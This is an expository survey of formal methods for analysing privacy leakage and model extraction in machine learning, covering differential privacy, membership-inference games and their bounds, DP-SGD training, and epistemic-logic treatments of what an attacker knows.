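# Formal Methods for Analysing Privacy Leakage and Model Extraction in Machine Learning

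## What models leak and what a formal guarantee says

A machine-learning model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model fits a set of data. Because the parameters depend on the data, a person with access to the finished model can sometimes recover the records used to train it. A person who can only send the model queries can sometimes work out the parameters, which may be a company's main asset. Much of the research on both kinds of leak is experimental. Researchers attack a model and report how often the attack succeeds. With formal methods, researchers instead define exactly what must not leak, then look for either a proof that it does not or a concrete case in which it does.

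### Attacks and access

In *membership inference* the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, an insurer that finds out one of its customers was among them learns the diagnosis. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses a study of this sort to make the point in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attack works because models tend to do better on the examples they trained on than on new ones. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, cite an experiment in which attackers guessed membership correctly more than 70 per cent of the time once a model's accuracy was 12 points higher on training data than on test data, and up to 100 per cent of the time once the gap passed 25 points. A small gap doesn't rule out leakage, because a model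 that performs well on new data can still memorise individual records.

*Data reconstruction* recovers the contents of records. An email assistant trained on a firm's correspondence might complete the opening of a letter to a colleague with that colleague's real home address. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that an attacker can rebuild almost a whole database from the answers to simple counting questions, if the answers are too many and too accurate. The US Census Bureau later studied the same risk in its own data, and the results were one reason it adopted formal privacy protection for the 2020 census. Use of the related term "model inversion" varies. NIST uses it only for attacks that produce a typical member of a class, such as a face resembling those in the training set, while *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, applies it to any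 recovery of private information about a record, even a single hidden attribute.

*Model extraction* targets the model itself. A lender might sell credit scores online for a few cents a query. A rival could submit thousands of invented applicants and use the scores to compute the model's parameters or train a copy that behaves the same way. Strictly, as *SoK* acknowledges, this breaches the confidentiality of a model rather than the privacy of a person. The two subjects still belong together because the rival can then use the copy for membership inference or reconstruction, at leisure and without paying for queries.

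How much an attacker can do depends on what the owner exposes. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the architecture and all the parameters, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. With *black-box* access, the attacker chooses inputs and sees only outputs. *Grey-box* access covers intermediate cases, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box outputs can be more or less detailed. One photo service may return scores (cat 0.93, fox 0.05), while another returns only the label "cat", which is *hard-label access*. Withholding the scores gives the attacker less information but does not rule out leakage. Jegorova and colleagues describe membership attacks that need only labels. The attacker alters an input in small steps and measures how much change it takes before the label switches, which tends to be more for training examples.

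### Differential privacy

A defence that defeats every known attack may fail against the next one. Differential privacy (DP) avoids this difficulty because its definition does not mention attacks at all. It comes from a 2006 conference paper, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) revised for a journal as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. In the two-parameter form now in wide use, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

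Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′, meaning datasets that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs. M can be anything that takes in data and releases a result. For a statistical office it might be the calculation of a table. For a machine-learning company it is the whole training run, and the output is the finished set of parameters. The probabilities come only from M's own random choices, so the guarantee needs no assumption about where the data came from or what an attacker already knows. It also follows that M has to be random. A deterministic procedure cannot satisfy the definition unless it ignores its data.

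With δ at zero, the inequality caps the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome. The cap is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10, where the guarantee still holds but gives little assurance. The term δ allows a small amount of extra probability beyond this cap. Dwork and colleagues consider a procedure that publishes each record in full with some small probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, yet it exposes about a thousand people each time it runs on a database of a million. For this reason, δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

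DP limits only the harm that comes from taking part in a study, so it does not stop anyone from learning general facts and applying them to a particular person. In an example from the same paper, an adversary knows that Alice smokes, reads a differentially private study linking smoking to lung disease, and concludes that Alice is at high risk. Alice may well object to this inference, but the adversary would have drawn it even if she had stayed out of the study.

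The definition also leaves open what a "record" is and what it means for two datasets to differ in one. Some authors count datasets as differing in one record when a record is added or removed, and others when one is replaced. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record implies only 2ε for replacing one. If one person contributes k records, the guarantee for that person weakens from ε to kε.

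### Sensitivity and noise

To satisfy the definition, a procedure needs enough randomness to hide any one record, and the amount depends on how much one record can change the answer. The *global sensitivity* of a function is the largest change between any two neighbouring datasets. Dwork and colleagues proved that adding noise from the Laplace distribution, with scale equal to the global sensitivity divided by ε, gives DP with δ = 0. Laplace noise of scale λ has density (1/2λ)·e^(−|y|/λ), which peaks sharply at zero and falls by a factor of e with each step of length λ in either direction.

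Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain condition, and the true count is 40. Without one of those 40 patients, the count would be 39. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so the global sensitivity is 1, and for ε = 1 the noise has scale 1.

Suppose the hospital publishes 42. If the true count was 40, the noise was +2, which has density ½e^(−2), or about 0.068. If the true count was 39, the noise was +3, which has density ½e^(−3), or about 0.025. The first density is e, or about 2.72, times the second. If the hospital had published 38, the densities would have been 0.068 and 0.184, and the second would have been 2.72 times the first. For any published value t, the ratio is at most e, because the distances from t to 40 and from t to 39 differ by at most 1, and the density falls by a factor of e for each unit of distance. So no value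 or range of values is more than 2.72 times as likely with Anna in the data as without her, or the reverse. An observer who began at even odds on whether Anna was in the data can become at most 73 per cent confident that she was.

The noise reduces accuracy modestly. It exceeds 3 in either direction about 5 per cent of the time, and it does not grow with the database, so a count of 40,000 would have the same error as a count of 40.

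The median of unbounded data has infinite global sensitivity, as *Beyond Global Sensitivity via Inverse Sensitivity* notes, though on realistic data one record barely moves it. *Local sensitivity* is the largest change that one record can make to the dataset actually in hand. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011) explain in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* that scaling noise to local sensitivity fails to protect privacy, because the amount of noise itself reveals something about the data. Suppose seven people report incomes between zero and €1 million. In dataset A, five report zero and two report a million. The median is zero and no single change can move it, so the local sensitivity is zero. Dataset B is a neighbour in which one of the zeros has become a million. Its median is also zero, but one more such change would make it a million, so its local sensitivity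 is a million. Noise proportional to local sensitivity would therefore be zero for A and very large for B. A published median of exactly zero then has probability 1 under A and probability 0 under B, so anyone who sees it can tell the two apart with certainty.

*Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026) also attributes the problem to the scale of the noise, which can change sharply between neighbouring datasets. Nissim and colleagues addressed this with *smooth sensitivity*, an upper bound on local sensitivity that changes only slowly between neighbouring datasets. Individual differential privacy (iDP) instead weakens the guarantee, requiring it only for one given dataset and its neighbours.

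### From a count to a trained model

Two further properties make DP usable for anything more complex than a count. The first is *composition*. If several procedures run on the same data, their ε values add up, even when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. If the hospital answered the same query ten times with fresh noise, a reader could average the answers and cancel much of the noise. Under composition, ten releases at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 10. The rule applies even when organisations don't coordinate. If two hospitals share some patients and each publishes at ε, those patients have a joint guarantee of 2ε. Practitioners therefore treat ε as a budget and track its use with programs called privacy accountants, which give tighter bounds than plain addition.

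The other property is *post-processing*. Computing something from a differentially private output can't weaken the guarantee unless the computation goes back to the data. The hospital can therefore round its 41.7 to 42 with no further privacy loss. If a model's training procedure satisfies DP, the guarantee applies to its parameters and to every score or label later computed from them, so one proof covers white-box, black-box and hard-label attackers.

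DP-SGD, the standard private training method, uses both. At each step of ordinary training, the program takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which the parameters should move to fit that example better) and moves the parameters along the average. DP-SGD first clips every gradient to a maximum length, which caps the sensitivity of the sum. It then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that cap before updating the parameters. A procedure called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. The trainer chooses ε and δ in advance and sets the noise to match, as *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes.

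Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch under DP-SGD. Training ran for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch, and gave a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Private training made the model less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent, against 40 per cent for Google's non-private model of similar size. Its developers judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

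The guarantee also covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), not a whole document or a person. The training mixture could draw the same document up to seven times, and *VaultGemma* treats repeated sequences as separate records. By the group rule, a document present in seven sequences has a guarantee of ε = 14 rather than 2, which allows a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, and δ is larger as well. A tighter analysis might lower this bound, but the reported ε = 2 does not apply to such a document.

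### What counts as a formal method

Any formal method needs a *specification*, which states a property exactly, and a proof that a particular system has that property. The DP inequality is a specification, and the reasoning about Anna was a short proof. Most proofs in the field are similar but longer, and long proofs contain mistakes.

A *proof assistant* is software that checks proofs. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are the best-known examples. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. This removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but the software does not check whether the definitions are well chosen. If the user defines privacy for a single dataset and its neighbours, as in iDP, the software will certify a theorem about that weaker property, which a reader could mistake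 for full DP. The theorem also concerns the program as the user modelled it, which may differ from the code that runs.

*Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) contrasts deductive verification, which can express almost anything but relies on a person to guide the proof, with more automatic techniques. Model checking exhaustively examines a simplified model of a program, and its answers are exact for that model. Abstract interpretation works directly on the code and replaces exact values with approximations that are easier to track.

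An analysis that uses these rougher values can still be *sound*, meaning that it never declares a leaking system safe, though it may raise false alarms. Urban illustrates this with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, which comes to €14.20. A shopper with €15 who rounds every price up to the next euro gets €16 and puts something back unnecessarily, which is a false alarm. Rounding up to the next half euro gives exactly €15, and the false alarm disappears. Rounding up never underestimates the bill, but rounding to the nearest euro can, and the shopper might then not have enough money.

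The same thing happens inside a neural network. In one of Urban's examples, the inputs to a tiny network lie between 0 and 1, and the network picks the larger of two outputs. Tracking each unit's range separately gives output ranges of [0, 10] and [−4, 4]. Because these overlap, the analysis cannot prove that the network's decision stays the same, even though it does. Tracking how the units depend on one another narrows the ranges to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which proves that the first output is always larger for the permitted inputs.

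A *constraint solver* takes a list of logical or arithmetic conditions and finds values that satisfy all of them, or shows that none exist. Mixed-integer programming is the variety that matters most for neural networks. Its conditions are linear, and some of its variables may take only whole-number values. That suits a ReLU network, whose hidden units each output max(0, z). Suppose z must lie between a negative number L and a positive number U. Then a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, together with the conditions

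y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ z − L·(1 − a)

forces y to equal max(0, z) exactly. With a = 1 the second and fourth conditions pin y to z, and with a = 0 the first and third pin it to zero. Write these lines for every unit, add a condition describing the leak, and the solver can search the whole network for it. If it finds a solution, anyone can check that solution by running the network. If it reports that there is none, the property holds for every input in the range, up to numerical error in the solver. The trouble is the third possibility, that it runs out of time. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so thirty of them already allow about a billion.

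### Upper and lower limits

A proof gives an upper limit on leakage that holds, under its assumptions, for every attack, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A successful attack gives a lower limit, because it shows that at least that much leaks, and an unsuccessful attack gives neither limit.

An auditor could run the program that releases the hospital's count a million times on the data with Anna and a million times without her. If some range of outputs turns up five times as often in one set of runs as in the other, and the difference is too large to be chance, then ε is at least ln 5, about 1.6. A program can leak more than a correct proof of ε = 1 allows if it differs from the program in the proof. Such mismatches arise easily. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), a paper on auditing DP software, identifies calibrating noise correctly to sensitivity as the core difficulty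 in implementing any DP procedure. Even rounding decimal numbers inside a computer can make an output possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour.

*VaultGemma* tests its model for memorisation by prompting it with the first 50 tokens of roughly a million training samples and checking whether it continues with the next 50. The test detected no exact or approximate memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every non-private Gemma model compared. The positive results show that those older models leak, and they set a lower limit on how much. VaultGemma's null result is encouraging, but it shows only that one attack failed, and a different attack could still succeed. Any assurance against other attacks comes from the privacy proof, which covers single sequences at ε ≤ 2.

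An upper limit on leakage can be so high that it rules out very little. According to NIST, the 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, which taken at face value allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 300 million. The real leakage is generally believed to be far lower. The analysis covers the worst case and is often loose, so NIST recommends empirical audits alongside the theory. Marketing tends to omit these qualifications. In announcing its guidelines for evaluating DP guarantees, NIST gave the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database, which no value of ε can guarantee if the release carries any information.

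DP places no upper limit on model extraction. The noise in DP-SGD hides the influence of individual records on the parameters, but an attacker can copy those parameters through queries as easily as any others.

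## Privacy attacks defined as games, and what can be proved about them

Cryptographers often define security through a game. A *challenger* follows a fixed list of steps, some of them random, and an attacker sees part of the result and tries to guess a secret. A cipher is secure if no attacker can win much more often than by blind guessing. Wu and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in 2016. Many variants followed, some with small differences that changed their meaning. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, put the variants into one notation and proved which kinds of protection imply which others. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security. This is a different work from the survey of explanation attacks cited earlier.)

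### The membership game

The standard game for membership inference comes from Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. The attacker knows the training algorithm, the size n of the training set, and the distribution of the data, meaning how common each possible record is in the population. As Salem and colleagues restate it, the game runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws n records at random from the distribution. These form the training set.
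2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record z at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh z from the distribution.
4. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
5. The attacker receives the model and z, and guesses how the coin fell.

Suppose each record describes a patient. If the coin lands heads, the attacker receives a record z from a patient whose data was used to train the model. If it lands tails, z comes from another patient in the same population. Without the model, the attacker cannot tell these cases apart, because z has the same distribution in both. Any success rate above 50 per cent therefore comes from access to the model.

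This depends on the challenger drawing the fresh record in step 3 from the whole population. Some published games draw it only from people outside the training set, and Salem and colleagues show that this can let an attacker succeed without using the model. Suppose half the population shares one identical record and the other half is spread over many rare ones. Any sizeable training set will almost certainly contain the common record, so under this rule it would hardly ever appear on tails, though it would appear half the time on heads. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the common record came up, and "non-member" otherwise, would be right about 75 per cent of the time. Drawing from the whole population prevents this, though a "fresh" record will occasionally be in the training set by chance.

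*Advantage* rescales the attacker's success so that blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1:

advantage = 2 · Pr[correct] − 1

An attacker who is right 75 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.5. The advantage also equals the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of members that the attacker calls members, minus the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. This follows because the coin is fair, so Pr[correct] = ½ · TPR + ½ · (1 − FPR).

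This definition makes it easy to prove that some models leak. Suppose the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model classifies z correctly. The TPR is then the model's accuracy on its training data and the FPR is its accuracy on new data, so the advantage is the difference between the two. If a model is 95 per cent accurate on its training data and 83 per cent accurate on new data, the attacker's advantage is 0.12. Yeom and colleagues also proved that a model can leak without such a gap, because a malicious training algorithm can produce a model that does well on new data but still reveals through its answers exactly who was in the training set. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, the 2020 journal version, shows that training an image classifier to withstand small changes to its inputs can also make it leak more. One attack on such a classifier predicted membership with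 up to 90 per cent accuracy.

### Average, individual and worst-case claims

This game picks the record at random, so a low advantage shows only that the attack does poorly on average. Suppose an attack recognises the 1 per cent of members with very unusual records and never wrongly calls anyone a member. Its advantage is only 0.01, although those members have no privacy against it. Many researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

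A game can instead fix a particular record, and its result then applies to that individual. The challenger must still decide at random whether to include the record. Otherwise the right answer never changes, and an attacker who always says "member" might win every time without learning anything.

If the attacker chooses the record, a limit on the attacker's advantage covers everyone, because the attacker will pick whoever is easiest to detect. The challenger can draw the rest of the training set at random, or the attacker can supply some of it, as in a poisoning attack. In the strictest game, which Salem and colleagues call *DP distinguishability*, the attacker chooses all the records but one and names two candidates for the last place. The challenger trains on one of the two resulting datasets, and the attacker guesses which one. This game makes the same comparison as the definition of differential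 privacy.

### How five privacy risks are related

Salem and colleagues compare DP distinguishing with four other goals: membership inference, data reconstruction, *attribute inference* and *property inference*. In the version of data reconstruction they consider, the attacker knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct that one. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record, such as a patient's age and address, and guesses the rest. In property inference, the attacker guesses a fact about the population the training set was drawn from, such as the proportion of smokers.

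A *reduction* turns any successful attack in one game into a successful attack in another. If every membership attack yields a DP distinguishing attack, a training procedure that resists distinguishing must also resist membership inference. A *separation* is a counterexample, a procedure that resists one attack but not another. Salem and colleagues found either a reduction or a separation for every pair.

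| If no attacker can succeed at | then none can succeed at | but one may still succeed at |
|---|---|---|
| DP distinguishing | membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction | property inference |
| Reconstruction | membership inference, attribute inference | DP distinguishing, property inference |
| Membership inference | attribute inference | reconstruction, DP distinguishing, property inference |
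| Attribute inference | membership inference | reconstruction, DP distinguishing, property inference |
| Property inference | none of the others | all of the others |

Some of these implications are weak in practice because a reduction can lose most of the attacker's advantage. A limit on reconstruction must be multiplied by the number of possible records to give a limit on membership inference. With a million possible records, a reconstruction limit of one in ten million gives a membership limit of 0.1, but a reconstruction limit of one in a thousand gives no useful limit. To get a membership limit from a limit on attribute inference, the multiplier is the number of values the hidden attribute can take.

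The reduction from DP distinguishing to membership inference preserves the attacker's advantage. A player who has a membership attack with an advantage of 0.3 can use it in the distinguishing game as follows. The player draws n − 1 records at random from the population, draws two more, z₀ and z₁, and submits them all. The challenger adds either z₀ or z₁ to the other records and trains a model. The player runs the membership attack on that model and z₀, then guesses z₀ if the answer is "member" and z₁ otherwise. The attack receives the same kind of input as in its own game, a model trained on n random records and a random record with an even chance of being one of them. It therefore succeeds at its usual rate, and the player's advantage is also 0.3. So if no distinguisher can have an advantage above 0.2, no membership attack can either.

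The converse implication fails, as a simple counterexample shows. Each record is a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the "model" is the sum of the bits. Suppose 10,000 patients took a test and the hospital publishes that 5,037 were positive. A membership attacker sees this total and one patient's result. The total for the other 9,999 patients typically varies by about 50 by chance, which hides any one person's contribution. Salem and colleagues prove that this attacker's advantage is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 here. A DP distinguisher, however, chose the other 9,999 results and knows that they add up to 5,036. It can subtract this from the published total to identify the last record as 1 with certainty, so its advantage is 1.

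The patients in this example are safe only while the attacker doesn't know the other results, so they have no protection against a hospital employee who has the rest of the file. The employee can also reconstruct the missing record by the same subtraction, so resisting membership inference does not imply resisting reconstruction.

Adding suitable noise to the total would satisfy DP but would not stop property inference. If 30 per cent of one population and 60 per cent of another would test positive, the totals for 10,000 patients from each would be near 3,000 and 6,000. Noise that hides one patient is too small to hide that difference, which becomes clearer with more patients.

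### Splitting a membership game in two

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) proposed a different membership game. For example, the challenger picks one of a city's hospitals at random and trains a model on its patients. If the coin lands heads, z is one of those patients, and if it lands tails, z is a patient from another hospital. Humphries and colleagues consider this more realistic because training data often come from one place whose people differ from people elsewhere.

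An attacker can win this game by recognising what kind of hospital the model came from, without detecting any individual. Salem and colleagues separate this from membership inference by adding an intermediate game. On heads, the challenger hands over a new patient's record from the same hospital instead of one from the training set. Any drop in the attacker's success is due to membership. Any success that remains comes from telling hospitals apart, which is property inference.

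Suppose an attacker answers "member" for 80 per cent of training patients, 75 per cent of other patients at the same hospital, and 15 per cent of patients elsewhere. The advantage in the game is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, of which 0.05 is membership inference and 0.60 is property inference. The general theorem is that the advantage cannot exceed the largest membership advantage at any one hospital plus the largest property advantage between any two hospitals.

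### How far differential privacy limits membership inference

Take two neighbouring datasets, D with Anna's record and D′ with someone else's in its place. Let S be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to answer "member" for Anna. The probability that training on D produces a model in S is the TPR, and the probability that training on D′ does so is the FPR. The definition of DP then becomes

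TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition also holds with the datasets exchanged, and for the models that lead to the answer "non-member":

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

As *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) points out, limits of this kind on an attacker who knows all the other records characterise DP completely. Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

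TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

With δ = 0, the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). Humphries and colleagues derived this limit, and by the reduction above it also applies to Yeom's game. Yeom and colleagues had proved a limit of e^ε − 1, which is useless once ε exceeds 0.69 because it is then greater than 1. The newer limit is the tightest possible from ε alone, because Izzo, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Membership Inference Privacy*, describe a procedure that reaches it. The training set is one of two known records, and the procedure outputs the correct one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

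| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible accuracy | Highest TPR when FPR is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88% | 0.74% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 0.1, an attacker can do little better than guess at random. At ε = 8, the limit barely excludes a perfect attack, but it still constrains an attacker who can tolerate very few false positives. With an FPR of one in 100,000, the TPR can be at most 3 per cent.

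Values of ε around 8 are nonetheless common. Izzo and colleagues quote the folklore that ε must be at most 1 in theory but can be as high as 10 in practice, whereas Humphries and colleagues conclude that ε ≥ 10 gives no worst-case guarantee on advantage. The folklore rests on experiments in which known attacks fall far short of the theoretical limit. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) cites a study in which models trained with ε above 5,000 still had some resistance to membership inference. These experiments do not establish an upper limit on leakage, because they test only known attacks.

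Part of the discrepancy comes from the way researchers report privacy. A procedure satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, and quoting only one discards most of what the analysis found. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) favours a guarantee with one parameter, μ, that describes the whole trade-off between the TPR and the FPR. Under *Gaussian DP*, the attacker's task is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. The attacker's advantage is therefore at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

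By their conversion, μ = 1.5 implies ε = 7.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That (ε, δ) pair alone only limits an attacker's advantage to 0.998, but the true limit for μ = 1.5 is 0.55. Training with a large ε can therefore be much more private than ε suggests, though only the fuller analysis can establish this. Some people would still be exposed, because the TPR could reach 5.6 per cent at an FPR of 0.1 per cent. For readers used to ε, Kulynych and Honkela suggest μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious equivalent.

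### When training records depend on one another

Humphries and colleagues object that these limits fail in their hospital game. DP compares datasets that differ in one record, but replacing one hospital's data with another's changes all n records. In the extreme case, where every patient at a given hospital has the same record, the group rule turns the factor e^ε into e^(nε). For 10,000 patients, even ε = 0.01 gives e^100, which is too large to be a meaningful limit.

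They also tested the point on neural networks trained with DP, using standard attacks that were not designed to exploit the dependence. They first sorted US census records into two clusters of similar people, trained on 10,000 records from one cluster and took the non-members from the other. At ε ≥ 1 the attacks came close to a perfect advantage. Clustering produces an artificially sharp divide, so they also tried milder ones. A model trained only on women at ε = 0.01 gave attackers about the same advantage as a model trained on a balanced sample with no privacy protection. The advantage was also considerably higher when they trained on one of four real heart-disease datasets, each from a different institution, than when they shuffled the four together. Dividing Texas hospital data by region produced a smaller increase.

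As Humphries and colleagues say, none of this contradicts the DP theorem, because the attacker has to distinguish different things in each game. In Yeom's game, the attacker must tell a training record from another record of the same origin. In the hospital game, a difference in origin is enough, and DP doesn't limit property inference. The gender experiment supports this reading, since the models were about as accurate on new people with the same gender mix as on the training set, especially at small ε. An attack that judges membership by the size of the model's errors would struggle to separate those two groups, so it was probably detecting the kind of person rather than the person's presence in the data.

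Izzo and colleagues argue that some success at membership inference is unavoidable. Suppose researchers publish a model that predicts blood pressure in patients with a chronic disease, and the disease changes how blood pressure relates to other measurements. Anyone whose readings fit the model is more likely to have the disease, and so more likely to have been in the study. A model that did not allow this inference would be useless. They therefore argue for measuring membership inference against the population the data came from.

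That is the right standard for testing whether a training procedure exposes individuals, but it leaves out some real harms. An insurer who works out that a customer belongs to the group from which a clinic drew its model's training data has learned something sensitive, whether or not the customer's own record was used. DP does not prevent this kind of inference, as in the example of Alice the smoker.

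### Guarantees against membership inference alone

DP usually reduces accuracy, and several researchers have looked for a guarantee that reduces it less by covering only membership. In the definition by Izzo and colleagues, the owner starts from a fixed parent dataset and trains on a randomly chosen half. The training procedure has *η-membership inference privacy* if, for every record, no attacker can guess with accuracy above ½ + η whether it was in the chosen half. The records may depend on one another, because the randomness comes from the choice of half. The definition in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) also starts from a parent dataset and allows such dependence.

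Every ε-DP procedure meets Izzo's definition with η = 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) − ½, which is 0.23 at ε = 1. The converse is false. A procedure that publishes each training record with a tiny probability meets the definition for a small η, but it is not ε-DP for any finite ε, because a record can appear in the output only if it was in the training set.

The weaker guarantee is attractive because it can need less noise. Izzo and colleagues construct a dataset for which the noise needed for DP grows exponentially with the number of records, while the noise needed for their guarantee stays constant. They built that example to show the gap, and for an ordinary average DP needs less noise. For example, an analyst might have 10,000 yes-or-no records, half of them yes, and publish the average of a random half while limiting attackers to 60 per cent accuracy. The formula Izzo and colleagues use for a single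 number gives a noise scale of about 19, although the average lies between 0 and 1. Laplace noise with a scale of 0.0005 gives DP with ε = 0.41 and the same 60 per cent limit.

The definition limits only accuracy averaged over all outputs, so it permits rare outputs that expose someone completely. An accuracy of ½ + η allows a TPR of up to FPR + 2η (the paper's theorem has η in place of 2η, which is too low). The definition hides which half a record fell into, but not whether the record was in the original dataset. It does not protect against an attacker who already knows that a person took part and wants to find out which record is theirs. Izzo and colleagues leave open how the guarantee weakens when an owner releases several results from the same data.

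Leemann and colleagues criticise the focus on average accuracy and instead bound the whole trade-off between the two error rates. They assume that the attacker cannot plant records in the training set and that the target is a typical record rather than a chosen outlier. Under these assumptions, they prove that ordinary training offers some protection without added noise, because the other records in each batch partly hide the target's gradient. The result is an approximation for large batches. For one training step, μ is roughly √(d/n), where d is the number of trained parameters and n is the batch size.

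The protection is therefore useful when there are few parameters and large batches. In one of their experiments, they trained only the 650 parameters in the last layer of an image classifier and needed no noise for any μ above 0.86. With the billion parameters and batches of 518,000 used for VaultGemma, the same estimate would give a μ of about 44 without noise, and an attacker's advantage can already reach 0.997 at μ = 6. The guarantee also depends on the attacker not knowing the other records, as in the example of the published total of test results.

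It is possible to keep DP's worst-case datasets and weaken only the measure of success. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) calculates limits on advantage for DP-SGD directly, without going through ε. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, reduce such a calculation to one line. They consider training in which each epoch, or pass through the data, uses every record once at a randomly chosen step. With M steps per epoch, E epochs, and noise equal to σ times the clipping length, they prove that

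accuracy ≤ ½ + ¼ · √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1)

For 1,000 steps per epoch, ten epochs and σ = 1, no attacker can exceed 53.3 per cent. In experiments, attacks on an image network stayed close to chance. On a linear model, the best attack almost reached the exact limit, which was computed numerically and is slightly below the value the formula gives.

Even an accuracy of 53.3 per cent can be harmful. It corresponds to an advantage of 0.066, which would allow an attacker to identify 6.6 per cent of members with no false positives. In DP terms, the guarantee is ε = 0 with δ = 0.066, and that δ is far too large for any sizeable dataset.

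## Logics of knowledge and measures of information flow

A membership game measures a leak by how often an attacker guesses right. Computer scientists also describe leaks by stating what an observer knows after seeing a system's output, or by measuring how much the observer learns about a secret from that output. Both approaches began outside machine learning, and researchers have since applied them to differential privacy and to trained models.

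### What an attacker knows

*Epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge, starts from a set of *possible worlds*, each a complete way things might be, and links the worlds that an observer cannot tell apart. In a given world, the observer knows a statement φ (written K φ) if φ is true in every linked world, and considers φ possible (P φ) if φ is true in at least one.

Suppose three patients, Anna, Ben and Carla, take a test, and the hospital publishes that two were positive. Of the eight possible worlds, three remain, in which the positive patients are Anna and Ben, Anna and Carla, or Ben and Carla. Anna is positive in only two of these, so the observer does not know her result. An observer who has already seen Ben's negative result knows that Anna is positive, because the only remaining world is the one in which she and Carla are positive.

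This definition works for exact answers but not for noisy ones. With Laplace noise, any database can produce any published number, so no single number rules out any world. By this definition, an observer would know nothing about Anna whether ε is 0.1 or 100.

*Statistical Epistemic Logic* (Kawamoto, 2019) treats each possible world as a probability distribution. For example, a coin may be fair in one world and land heads 40 per cent of the time in another. One flip hardly distinguishes the two worlds, but 500 flips usually do. Kawamoto therefore links two worlds when the distributions of what the observer sees are within a threshold ε of each other, using a distance measure that suits the problem. The logic assigns no probabilities to the worlds, which suits security because an analyst seldom knows how likely an attacker thinks each database is.

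For DP, each world is a database together with the distribution of outputs it produces. If two databases give the same set of outputs the probabilities p and q, the distance between them is the largest value of |ln(p/q)| over all such sets. Kawamoto's formula for DP is then

⋀_(d) ( φ_d → ⋀_(d′ ∈ Ψ(d)) P_ε φ_d′ )

Here φ_d means "the database is d", Ψ(d) is the set of d's neighbours, the arrow means "if … then", and ⋀ means that the statement holds for every item listed. In words, whichever database the hospital holds, an observer of the output still considers every neighbouring database possible.

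In the earlier example of a count with Laplace noise at ε = 1, the world where the true count is 40 is linked to 39 and 41 but not to 38, which lies at a distance of 2. In world 40, the observer therefore "knows" that the count is not 38. But the observer also considers world 39 possible, and in that world they would not know this. So the observer knows the fact without knowing that they know it. Kawamoto points out that this can happen when the threshold is above zero.

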